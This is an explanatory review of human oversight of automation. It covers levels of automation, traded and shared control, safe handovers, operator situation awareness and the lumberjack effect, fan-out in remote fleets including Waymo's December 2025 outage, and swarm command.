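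Sheridan and Verplank limited their table to single decisions, and its title referred to "a single elemental decisive step". A teleoperated robot arm is at level 1 for the path of its hand and at level 10 for the torque in its elbow, which no operator can veto. Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

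### Six levels for cars, none for aircraft

The car industry rates whole vehicles on a scale from the engineering society SAE International, which has six levels from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (the car does). In *Enough Fluff*, a paper from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Kaliardos (2022) shows how much this scale leaves out by counting the functions involved in driving. These include at least speed control, steering and responding to events. Each has a normal and a fallback form, each involves checking whether conditions are suitable, and each includes both decisions and actions, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 functions. If each could go to either the person or the machine, there would be 2²⁴ allocations, or about 17 million. Most would be pointless, but six levels is still a drastic reduction.

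Level 1, for example, means the car controls its speed or its steering, and level 2 means it controls both. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that the standard excludes emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both act on the car's movement. So this scale also omits the most common form of shared control on the road.

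The FAA does not use levels of automation to approve aircraft designs. Its specialists examine each function, of which there may be hundreds, and how the functions interact. Kaliardos explains that categories would hide the details they need. Some airlines tried rigid levels in their rules for pilots but dropped them because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids in combinations that do not fit a single scale.

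### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues propose coactive design, in which designers begin with the interdependence between person and computer. For each step of a job, the designer lists what each needs from the other to do its part. To approve an action, for example, a person needs to know what the action is, the reasoning behind it and the computer's confidence level. The computer needs the approval and any limits on what it may do.

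Some of these needs are hard constraints, and the job stops if they aren't met. Others are soft, such as the need to be told that the machine is running late. Johnson and colleagues suggest that supporting the soft ones distinguishes great teams from good ones, but this is an observation they don't back with measurements.

Three requirements summarise the approach:

- Observability (the 2011 article calls it transparency) means that each party can see the other's relevant state and intentions.
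- Predictability means that each can anticipate the other well enough to rely on it.
- Directability means that each can change what the other does.

Two arms at level 6 might each have a ten-second countdown. One outlines the bottle it has chosen and lets the operator tap a different one, while the other shows only the countdown and a stop button. Both are at the same level, but only the first gives the operator a fair chance of catching and correcting a wrong choice. Belsare and colleagues' experiment with feedback about the goal the robot had inferred supports the same point for shared control.

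Shneiderman accepts the need for human direction but rejects the idea of computers as teammates or "co-active partners", preferring to treat them as tools for which people are responsible. The dispute matters more for responsibility than for interface design, because an operator needs to see which bottle the robotic arm has chosen either way.

### What defenders of levels still claim

The engineer David Kaber opened a 2018 debate on levels of automation in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber conceded that experiments had given inconsistent results, but argued that levels were convenient and that nobody should discard them without a replacement. Kaber proposed more detailed levels that would describe how people respond to each allocation of tasks. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber's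 version of SAE level 3, for instance, would involve the person more in navigation and monitoring.

Other defenders value the intermediate levels of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored them as a way to keep operators involved. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens argued that simplifying some parts of the theory and elaborating others could address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

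Jamieson and Skraaning replied that 65 years was a long time for a theory to remain in its infancy. They examined a review of 18 experiments that supported predictions from levels of automation, and found that only four had used participants other than students. Those four, together with their own study of nuclear operators, gave little support for the predictions in complex work. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated drilling where Clinton Chapman, a software architect, asked whether anyone there found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

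Sheridan's more modest defence is that the levels in the original report were never meant as design guidance, so the complaint that they give none is fair only against people who use them that way. Sheridan also doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science.

By 2019 the two sides were closer than the debate suggests. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, uses levels at the start of a project to sketch possible divisions of work, then uses coactive design once engineers know what the machine can do and have prototypes to test. This seems sensible, because an interdependence table for a whole car would be enormous, and nobody can fill it in before deciding roughly who does what. Once that sketch exists, the designer should rate each decision separately and drop the overall number.

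### Trading control during a task

A fixed level also can't describe a machine that changes modes as it works, as in traded control, where the operator and the automated controller take turns. They can also trade control of one function while sharing control of another. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, while a motor in the steering wheel provides guidance. The driver and the car trade control of speed and share control of steering.

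In the simplest case, the operator chooses when control changes hands. Inagaki (2018) gives a hypothetical example in *権限共有と権限委譲*, a text on sharing and trading authority. A driver is following a car on cruise control when another driver wants to merge. The first driver switches the system off, makes room, and switches it on again, so control of speed passes from the system to the driver and back.

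Machines can also start the change. An emergency brake takes over because a collision is near, and an automated car may change mode when it reaches a certain place. De Winter and colleagues also mention cars that return to manual control when they detect that the driver is distracted. That might recover the driver's attention, but it gives the car to someone who is looking elsewhere. (A safety monitor can also start a switch, to a fallback.)

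When the division of work varies while the machine runs, engineers call the arrangement adjustable autonomy or adaptive automation. In mixed-initiative systems, either the person or the machine can propose a change, and the two can negotiate. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* describes a design in which automation that is losing capability consults the operator. It fits its message to the level at which the operator is working and times it according to what the operator is doing. For example, an operator who has been choosing bottles would learn that the arm can no longer reach the back row, instead of receiving a fault code for its fourth joint. A review for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, found that adaptive automation improved performance and operators' understanding, but that research was limited.

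Whether a machine should ever take control uninvited is disputed, because many engineers hold that people must have final authority. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, answer that it depends on the situation, and use probability theory to support trades that the machine initiates. A simplified calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that a collision is really coming, r the probability that the driver will react in time, C the harm of a collision and c the harm of braking for nothing. If braking would prevent the collision, the car should brake by itself when

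p (1 − r) C > (1 − p) c

With p = 0.5, C = 1,000 and c = 20, the right side is 10. If the driver has a 20% chance of reacting in time, the left side is 400, so the car should brake. If that chance is 99%, the left side is 5, so the car should leave the braking to the driver.

The calculation depends on an accurate value of p. Shneiderman cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated system relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the aircraft and the airflow. The manual did not mention the system, and Boeing had not trained pilots to override it. A faulty sensor could therefore trigger a change of control when none was needed, and the pilots did not know how to take control back.

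### What a safe handover needs

When an operator takes over from a program, the arm and the hand controller may be in mismatched positions. While SUPERMAN ran a program, its arm moved and the operator's hand controller stayed still. If the arm had started copying the controller as soon as the operator took over, it would have jumped. For example, with a gap of 20 centimetres and a spring-like link with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, the force would be 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 litres of water. SUPERMAN therefore had a separate "takeover" state for resolving the mismatch before manual control began. A modern system can instead reset the offset between hand and arm so that neither has to move.

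The operator also needs time to understand the situation. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, warns that people become less able to take over as automation becomes more reliable. Allowing for both problems, a planned handover from machine to person might go as follows:

1. The automated controller announces which functions it will give up, why, and by when.
2. It keeps control while the operator looks at the scene.
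3. The system matches the operator's controls to the machine's current motion.
4. The operator accepts with a deliberate action that is hard to perform by accident.
5. The automated controller lets go, and the display shows who now controls each function.
6. If the operator has not accepted by the deadline, the machine goes to its fallback, such as pulling over.

Pilots who fly together hand over control with a spoken procedure. One offers the controls, the other announces that they have them, and the first confirms it. The first pilot has to keep flying until the other makes that announcement. Automation that has already failed cannot keep control while a person gets ready, so the fallback has to come before the handover.

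### When nobody is steering

Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway at 108 kilometres an hour. The driver reaches for a bottle of water and nudges the wheel with a knee. The software registers the nudge as a takeover, stops steering and changes a small icon from green to grey. The driver does not notice and thinks the car is still in control, although the software has recorded that the driver is.

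The road bends gently, with a radius R of 1,000 metres, and the car carries straight on. After t seconds it has strayed from its lane by about

(vt)² / 2R = 0.45 t² metres

With 0.8 metres between the car and the line, it leaves the lane after 1.3 seconds. The driver has barely picked up the bottle.

This is a mode error, in which the driver acts in a way that would suit one mode while the car is in another. De Winter and colleagues say that such errors are more likely when a system has many modes and can switch between them automatically. One real case they list is the ferry *Seastreak Wall Street*, which struck a pier in Manhattan in 2013 because its captain did not realise that the propulsion system was in a backup mode.

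Clearer labels may help a little. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) proposed telling consumers whether they are "driving" or "riding", so that they know who is responsible. Surveys showed mixed benefits compared with the SAE levels, and a label printed in a manual would not alert an occupied driver in time to take control.

A better remedy is for the car to yield immediately to a push on the wheel, in case the driver is avoiding a cyclist, but to resume steering unless the driver confirms the takeover by keeping hold of the wheel. The driver and the car may occasionally steer against each other, but this is acceptable because the driver feels the resistance at once, whereas there may be nothing to feel when neither is steering.

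Shared control keeps the driver's hands on the wheel all the time, so there is no sudden handover. De Winter and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether it is better than traded control. One argues that guidance through the steering wheel keeps drivers involved and able to catch errors, while another argues that traded control offers more for road safety. They settle on shared control for moderately complex surroundings and traded control for simple ones. Only a few studies have compared the two directly.

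## What each mode does to the operator: experiments on workload, attention and error

Few studies compare modes of control directly, but Lin and colleagues did so with a remote robot arm. Their 13 participants watched the arm through two cameras and moved it with a handheld virtual-reality controller. In each trial, they sorted three coloured objects into matching boxes.

In manual control, a form of teleoperation, the participant steered the arm throughout. In supervisory control, the arm carried out a planned sequence by itself while the participant confirmed its actions or took over to correct them. Lin and colleagues use "shared control" to mean the button-press form of traded control, in which the participant brought the hand close and the arm finished the grasp or placement. The software used the participant's gaze and the position of the hand to infer which object the participant wanted.

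### An arm that makes no mistakes

In the first study the automation was reliable, and each participant used every mode twice. The averages were:

| Measure | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Distance the robot's hand travelled | 4.5 m | 3.1 m | 1.9 m |
| Workload score (NASA-TLX questionnaire) | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Mental workload, estimated from the eyes | 77% | 50% | 33% |
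| Visual engagement (share of time looking at the task) | 71% | 63% | 48% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 57 | 77 | 93 |

Twelve of the 13 participants liked supervisory control best. Its times were also the most predictable, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for manual control.

Participants were less attentive under supervisory control. They looked at the relevant parts of the screen less than half the time and held their arms in a more relaxed posture, less ready to take over. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the task did not need constant attention. That is true of a robot arm that never errs, but this study could not show how reduced attention would affect the outcome when the arm does err.

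### An arm that does

In the second study, Lin and colleagues made the automation fail in one, two or three of the six actions. The errors in each trial were either all wrong choices or all missed grasps and placements. The same participants worked in the shared and supervisory modes, for 78 trials in each. They could correct an error only before the arm completed the action, so any error they missed spoiled the trial.

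Five trials failed under shared control and seven under supervisory control, a difference too small to favor either mode. Participants caught most of the errors in both modes, although some said that shared control kept them more engaged and better able to notice errors and respond. Supervisory control was still faster, but it no longer had the lower mental workload. Lin and colleagues suggest that an unreliable arm makes monitoring harder to a greater degree than it does correcting.

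When the arm made occasional errors, 12 of 13 participants still preferred supervisory control. When errors were frequent, five preferred it and five preferred manual control. Most people in the supervisory mode let the arm do five or six of the six actions and stepped in only to fix mistakes, though a few gave up on the automation and did nearly everything manually.

Their loyalty makes sense given the times in the first study. Supervisory control was 72 seconds faster than manual control, so three errors in a task would cancel the gain only if each took 24 seconds to correct. Twelve participants were more willing to use the automation if it missed grasps than if it picked wrong objects, because a missed grasp takes less effort to correct. Three disliked the higher level of automation because switching out of it to fix an error was tedious. One participant liked it even when it was unreliable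 because it left time for "other duties". That is sensible when sorting blocks, but less so when the other duties compete with watching for a dangerous mistake.

Most of the participants were experienced video-game players, and their average age was 26. The software also had the position of every object in advance, which real robots seldom have. The more serious limit is that errors occurred at least once in every six actions, in trials that lasted only minutes. The study is therefore good evidence about errors that people have reason to expect, but it provides little evidence about the first error after a month without any.

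### The ironies of automation

That rarer kind of failure is the subject of Bainbridge's 1983 paper. Its argument has roughly these steps:

1. Designers automate what they can. The operator is left to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the plant behaves and a current picture of its state.
3. People keep the skill and knowledge only by using them, and they build up the picture by working with the process.
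4. Automation takes away most of that work.
5. A takeover happens when something is wrong, so it demands more skill than normal operation does.
6. Monitoring doesn't fill the gap, because people cannot watch attentively for rare events for long.
7. Automation therefore leaves the operator a task that only someone already controlling the plant could do well.

Bainbridge had evidence for several of these steps. Experienced operators brought a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshot and made it oscillate. Since physical skills decay, an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner. Operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Bainbridge based the sixth step on Mackworth's vigilance experiments, in which even highly motivated people could not sustain effective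 visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happened. Having operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The main irony is that better automation makes the problem worse, because operators get less practice when takeovers are rare. The most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on training. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, which the next generation of operators would not have.

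The first step of the argument is the easiest to avoid. If a machine can stop cheaply and safely, nobody has to take over in a hurry, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown in such cases. A robot arm at a shelf can usually hold still, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Some failures develop within seconds, and Bainbridge thought these needed a reliable automatic response, however expensive. The argument is strongest when the machine cannot simply stop and a person has just enough time to help.

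The fourth step also has exceptions, some of which Bainbridge reported. In one study, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it freed them to think. They planned less in abnormal weather and similar conditions.

### Out of the loop

An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of what the automation is doing and are slow or unable to take over. They have lost situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. One cause is complacency, the habit of checking a system too little because it has always worked.

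In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. When the program failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide for themselves. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from actively working out the answer to passively receiving one. Reported workload did not differ consistently between levels of automation, so how hard the job feels may give operators little warning that they are losing awareness.

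Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) found a similar pattern with a simulated remote robot. As automation increased, routine performance tended to improve and workload to fall, but people were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to resume manual control. This looks like a small-scale version of Bainbridge's problem. However, an experiment lasting hours can detect lost awareness but not skills that decay over years.

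### The higher the tree

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that some of them published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, and its main result was that more automation helps while it works but does more damage when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying "the higher the tree, the harder it falls".

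The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. The stages of a task run from gathering and analysing information to deciding and acting, and a system ranked higher if it did more of the work at a given stage or extended to later stages. For each experiment, the meta-analysis calculated the rank correlation between degree of automation and each outcome. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose at every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell at every step.

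| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence for the first result is much the strongest. The average effect on workload was only borderline significant, and awareness fell with automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. One of those last two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, whose 30 participants also reported more workload as automation increased.

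The best-known finding is that operators perform much worse after a breakdown if the system had been choosing or recommending actions as well as gathering or analysing information. Six of the experiments compared systems that only handled information with systems that also chose or recommended an action, and the change from the first kind to the second had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. For the robot arm at the cluttered shelf, this would mean that outlining the right bottle on the screen is fairly harmless, but also choosing how to reach it leaves the operator much less prepared to do so unaided. The proposed explanation is that people understand and remember a situation better if they have to choose what to do about it.

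The explanation is plausible, but the correlation of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and two of the meta-analysts worked on both. A rank correlation also uses only the order of the results, so −0.90 shows that performance nearly always fell as automation rose, but not by how much.

In an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, participants controlled a simulated robot arm in routine conditions and when something went wrong. According to the meta-analysis, each increase in automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also reduced situation awareness.

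Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that supervisory control saves 39 seconds a task compared with shared control, as in Lin and colleagues' first study, but that each failure costs an extra hour because the operator is out of the loop. With p as the probability of failure, supervisory control saves time overall if

(1 − p) × 39 > p × 3,600

which is true if fewer than about one task in 93 fails. A designer might conclude that the answer is simply to make failures rarer. But rarer failures also mean less practice, and if the extra cost of each one grows to two hours, the threshold falls to about one in 186. The reliability that justifies the automation can also raise the cost of its failures.

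### Students and nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, who had objected that most of the 18 experiments used students, looked separately at the four that did not. None of the four found that automation reduced awareness. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured recovery, and it found that automation had no consistent effect on any outcome. They suspect that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, in which case more laboratory data would not help designers of power stations.

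*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full nuclear control-room simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although it was predicted to fall. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

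Wickens and colleagues replied that the wrong thing had failed. The automation guided operators through procedures, and it kept working throughout. What broke was a valve in the plant. By that standard, one could test whether drivers rely too much on satellite navigation by giving them a flat tyre. They also objected that:

- the awareness measure covered which plant readings mattered and not what those readings were at the time;
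- operators' own ratings did show them feeling more out of the loop as automation increased;
- eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference;
- the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection is good, so the experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. But valves do fail, and it is useful to know that the crews with more automation coped no worse. In their reply, Wickens and colleagues do not supply the missing evidence about experts. They accept that few such studies existed and call the question open. The trade-off is well supported for people who have just learned a task in a laboratory, but nobody has yet shown how large it is, or whether it exists, for licensed professionals with years of experience.

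### Drivers and air traffic controllers

Drivers who supervise automation far outnumber the laboratory students and licensed crews who do. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. All the studies compared manual driving with systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises.

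Drivers' mental workload did not differ significantly with the automation on or off, but with it on they were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that workload scores fell from 65 to 7 when participants moved from manual to supervisory control. The results may differ because supervising a car is harder than it seems. Vasta and Biondi cite one study that attributed a rise in workload to the effort of supervising for a long time. Drivers may also spend any effort they save on something other than the road.

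The analysis left out studies that looked only at takeovers, so it shows that drivers pay less attention, not that they recover worse. Even so, drivers may have little time to recover. A car that stops steering at 108 kilometres an hour in a gentle bend can leave its lane in 1.3 seconds, less than a two-second glance at a screen takes. In Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, the psychologist Ben Morrison points out that pilots may have several minutes to diagnose a problem and take control, while drivers have seconds. Pilots also retrain when their automation changes, which drivers don't have to do.

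Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested takeover in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. Participants managed simulated air traffic with software that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. Sometimes the software failed to resolve a conflict and the participant had to step in. Those with the lower degree of automation did so faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues' main objection to the nuclear experiment does not apply here, because the automation itself failed. However, the result is not evidence of how professional controllers would perform.

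None of these experiments covers remote assistance, in which the operator has not been watching beforehand. The agent in the Austin school-bus case joined a scene already in progress and had to understand it with no prior context. Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves a quarter of an hour to build that understanding.

### What keeps an operator able to intervene

Leaving some decisions to the operator is the measure with the most experimental support. The 2014 meta-analysis recommends it wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern, and Griffiths and colleagues' result also supports it. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) found that pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when the automation left the final decision to them than when it did everything. However, leaving decisions to the operator slows routine work, and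 no intermediate level of automation is known to avoid this.

However, an extra approval step does not always help. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer advice made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's. The operator needs to make part of the decision, such as choosing where to grip the bottle, rather than repeat work the software has already done.

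Some evidence suggests that better displays help. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) presents transparency as a benefit in an experiment with an imperfect air traffic control aid. Transparency here means that the automation shows what it is doing and why. The 2014 meta-analysis found no link between display type and recovery from failure, but it had too few experiments to rule one out.

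To keep operators' skills from decaying, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time in a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. Training could also let people experience failures of the automation. Earlier research had found that this affects how people work with automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included such training. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to add failures deliberately during real work, because operators would stop trusting the system.

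Designers can also make failures easier to see. A feedback controller tends to hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a robot's joint is wearing out, for instance, the motor pushes harder to keep the arm on its path, and the operator sees nothing wrong until the motor reaches its limit and the arm suddenly falls behind. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual compensation and to fail obviously instead of gradually. This is sound engineering advice, but these experiments did not test it.

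Making errors easy to correct has a more ambiguous effect. Lin and colleagues recommend controls for small corrective movements, and their participants valued being able to correct errors easily. But this ease also encouraged people to leave an unreliable arm switched on, which is safe only if they notice each error in time. For rare events that need a quick response, Bainbridge concluded that operators must have alarms, and possibly alarms on the alarms, even though too many flashing lights confuse people and false alarms lead them to ignore the others.

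## One operator, many machines: fan-out and swarms

An operator who oversees several machines can look closely at only one at a time. *Attune* (2026), a study of remote operators' attention, describes two ways of coping. Some operators watch many camera feeds continuously, while others wait for alerts and deal only with exceptions. In both cases, the other machines must run without help while the operator attends to one. Fan-out is the number of machines that one operator can oversee effectively.

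### Neglect time and interaction time

The usual estimate of fan-out needs two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again. Each robot goes through a cycle of length NT + IT and occupies the operator for IT of it, so the number of robots that fit into one cycle is

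fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 5. The operator spends 15 seconds on one robot, then 15 on each of four others, and returns to the first just as its 60 seconds run out.

*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) summarises experiments by Olsen and Wood, who estimated the best number of robots as roughly autonomous time divided by interaction time. People in their study assigned goals to simulated robots in a search task, and the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. Olsen and Wood suspected that this limit depended heavily on the task.

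The formula is optimistic because it assumes that robots need help at regular intervals. If both times instead vary randomly around the same averages, mostly short but occasionally long, queueing theory gives an average wait of 19 seconds each time one of the five robots needs help. The operator is still idle for a fifth of the time. If the average wait must not exceed 10 seconds, the operator can handle only three robots.

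Loss of situation awareness lowers fan-out further. An operator who turns to a robot after a minute elsewhere has to work out where it is and what it has been doing. If that takes 10 seconds, each contact lasts 25 seconds and fan-out falls to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4, even with perfectly regular requests. Poor displays make this worse. According to *FleetScape* (2026), many drone interfaces scatter information over separate camera feeds, data panels and maps, and operators must mentally rotate each view to match the drone's orientation. A robot may also wait because nobody has noticed that it needs help.

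Measured fan-out can be very low. In *Plan or not* (2014), participants worked with a robot in a search-and-rescue scenario while solving puzzles. The share of time they spent on the robot implied a fan-out of 1.66, or 2.30 if the robot could plan for itself. Even the robot that could plan took more than two-fifths of a person's time. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider a universal figure impractical because fan-out varies so much with the task, the interface and the robots' behaviour.

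### When every car asks at once

Any free remote agent can take the next request from a Waymo car, so one difficult case does not hold up a particular group of cars. This works well as long as the cars need help at different times.

Suppose 70 agents serve 3,000 cars, roughly the numbers Waymo gave in February 2026. The other figures here are assumptions. If a request takes 20 seconds, each agent can answer 180 an hour, and all 70 can answer 12,600. If each car sends one request an hour, the agents are busy less than a quarter of the time. They can just keep up with four requests per car an hour. If something makes every car send 12 requests an hour, the fleet sends 36,000 an hour, nearly three times what the agents can handle.

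A car waiting for an answer sends no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off. This happens when the cars still moving send a total of 12,600 requests an hour. At 12 requests each, that is 1,050 cars. The other 1,950 are stopped, waiting about nine minutes on average, although no car has broken down and every agent is working at full speed.

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of an intersection.

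Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) was the company's first account of the outage. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, which caused what Waymo called a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

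According to Waymo's January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above usual and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of those stops the car drove on by itself, and after the rest people had to retrieve it. Waymo notes that the count includes stops for ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour.

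Waymo also explained that a car that asks for confirmation waits for the answer. This makes the agent a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, so the car stays stopped if the agent is overloaded. Waiting is a sensible fallback for one car at one junction, but much less so for hundreds of cars in the same district.

Waymo has not published the number of requests, but the figures it did publish do not fit a simple shortage of staff. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a request within the same hour, 70 agents answering in 20 seconds could have handled them. Perhaps answers took much longer, fewer agents were available, or cars sent more than one request at each junction. Requests from Waymo's other cities and from cars stuck in the gridlock would have added to the load. The cause matters because hiring more agents would be a poor remedy if each answer took several minutes.

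The event that made Waymo's cars need remote assistance also made city staff need to reach the company, and there was a queue for that too. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

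Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking a region replaces hundreds of separate answers with one decision, but a mistake could affect every car there. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or when it would expand its capacity.

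### Which machine gets help first

Answering requests in order of arrival is fair but can be wasteful. Suppose one car blocks a junction, causes other people 10 units of delay a minute, and takes two minutes to sort out. A second car blocks one lane, causes 6 units a minute, and takes half a minute. Starting with the junction causes a total delay of 10 × 2 + 6 × 2.5 = 35 units, while starting with the lane causes 6 × 0.5 + 10 × 2.5 = 28. The best order ranks requests by delay per minute divided by the time needed, highest first, so a quick job can come before a more serious one.

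This rule treats the cars as independent, but Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the gridlock could require freeing particular cars first. Software that handles each car separately may not find that order. A better rule would also count the delay to every car stuck behind the front car when ranking it. Waymo told the March hearing that it was creating a triage system for operational problems, but the published accounts do not explain how the system ranks them.

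*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) proposes a scheduler that decides how long an operator should spend on each task and how long to rest between tasks. It uses a model in which people respond fastest when they are busy for a certain fraction of the time, and more slowly when they are more or less busy than that. Giving an operator requests without a break can therefore reduce the number they answer well.

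### Commanding a swarm as a group

Each car in a robotaxi fleet makes its own trip, usually unrelated to the others. In a swarm, the robots coordinate by local rules and the operator commands them as a group. In boids, a common model of flocking, each robot keeps away from neighbours that are too close, matches the average heading of those nearby, and moves towards their centre. These three rules make the flock move together without any robot planning for the whole.

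Ideally, one command reaches every robot, so 200 robots take no more of the operator's time than 20. Researchers call this scale invariance, and the fan-out formula does not apply to such a swarm, because the operator doesn't attend to the robots one by one. A 2016 survey by Kolling and colleagues describes four main ways to steer a swarm:

- Choosing a behaviour. The operator switches the swarm from searching to surrounding a building, for example.
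- Setting parameters, such as the distance between robots. Wider spacing covers more ground but may break radio links.
- Guiding leaders. The operator steers a few robots, and the rest follow because they match their neighbours' headings.
- Changing the environment, real or virtual. The operator might place markers on a map that attract or repel the robots.

In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the user marks regions of interest on a touch tablet. Each robot then keeps choosing movements that bring the swarm's coverage, averaged over time, closer to what the user requested. If the user gives a courtyard 60% of the weight, the swarm should spend about 60% of its time there. The robots divide the work among themselves, so the user can turn to something else.

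A swarm needs time to respond to a command, and an operator who sends the next one too early can do harm. Suppose a swarm is flying north at 2 metres a second, with a few stragglers 40 metres behind. The stragglers fly at 3 metres a second to catch up, and robots can relay commands up to 20 metres. If the operator orders a turn to the east immediately, the stragglers never come within range, so they continue north. A minute later the two groups are about 180 metres apart. If the operator waits 20 seconds, the stragglers are close enough to receive the command and the swarm turns together. Researchers call this effect neglect benevolence, because neglecting the swarm for a while improves the result. Operators find it hard to judge the right moment by eye, so a display that shows whether the swarm has settled would help.

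Scale invariance is also hard to achieve. Hunt and colleagues note that operators still need access to individual robots for jobs such as diagnosing faults. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder and became more emotionally aroused as the number of active robots rose.

Swarms also change size when robots fail or new ones arrive. Hunt and colleagues tested the effect on 34 people, who watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the workload. After a small increase, people tended to rate the workload the same or lower than if the swarm had been that size all along. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort persisted. When the swarm changed by eight or more drones, these differences disappeared, but accuracy fell when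 the swarm grew and improved when it shrank.

Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots gradually and removing them in large steps. The advice about adding them is more useful, because a sudden increase also led to more mistakes. But software could easily report a missing drone. The experiment also did not include giving commands or solving problems, which would take up most of a real operator's time.

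### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams took large groups of small drones and ground vehicles to mock towns on army training grounds. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's work at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that one person can.

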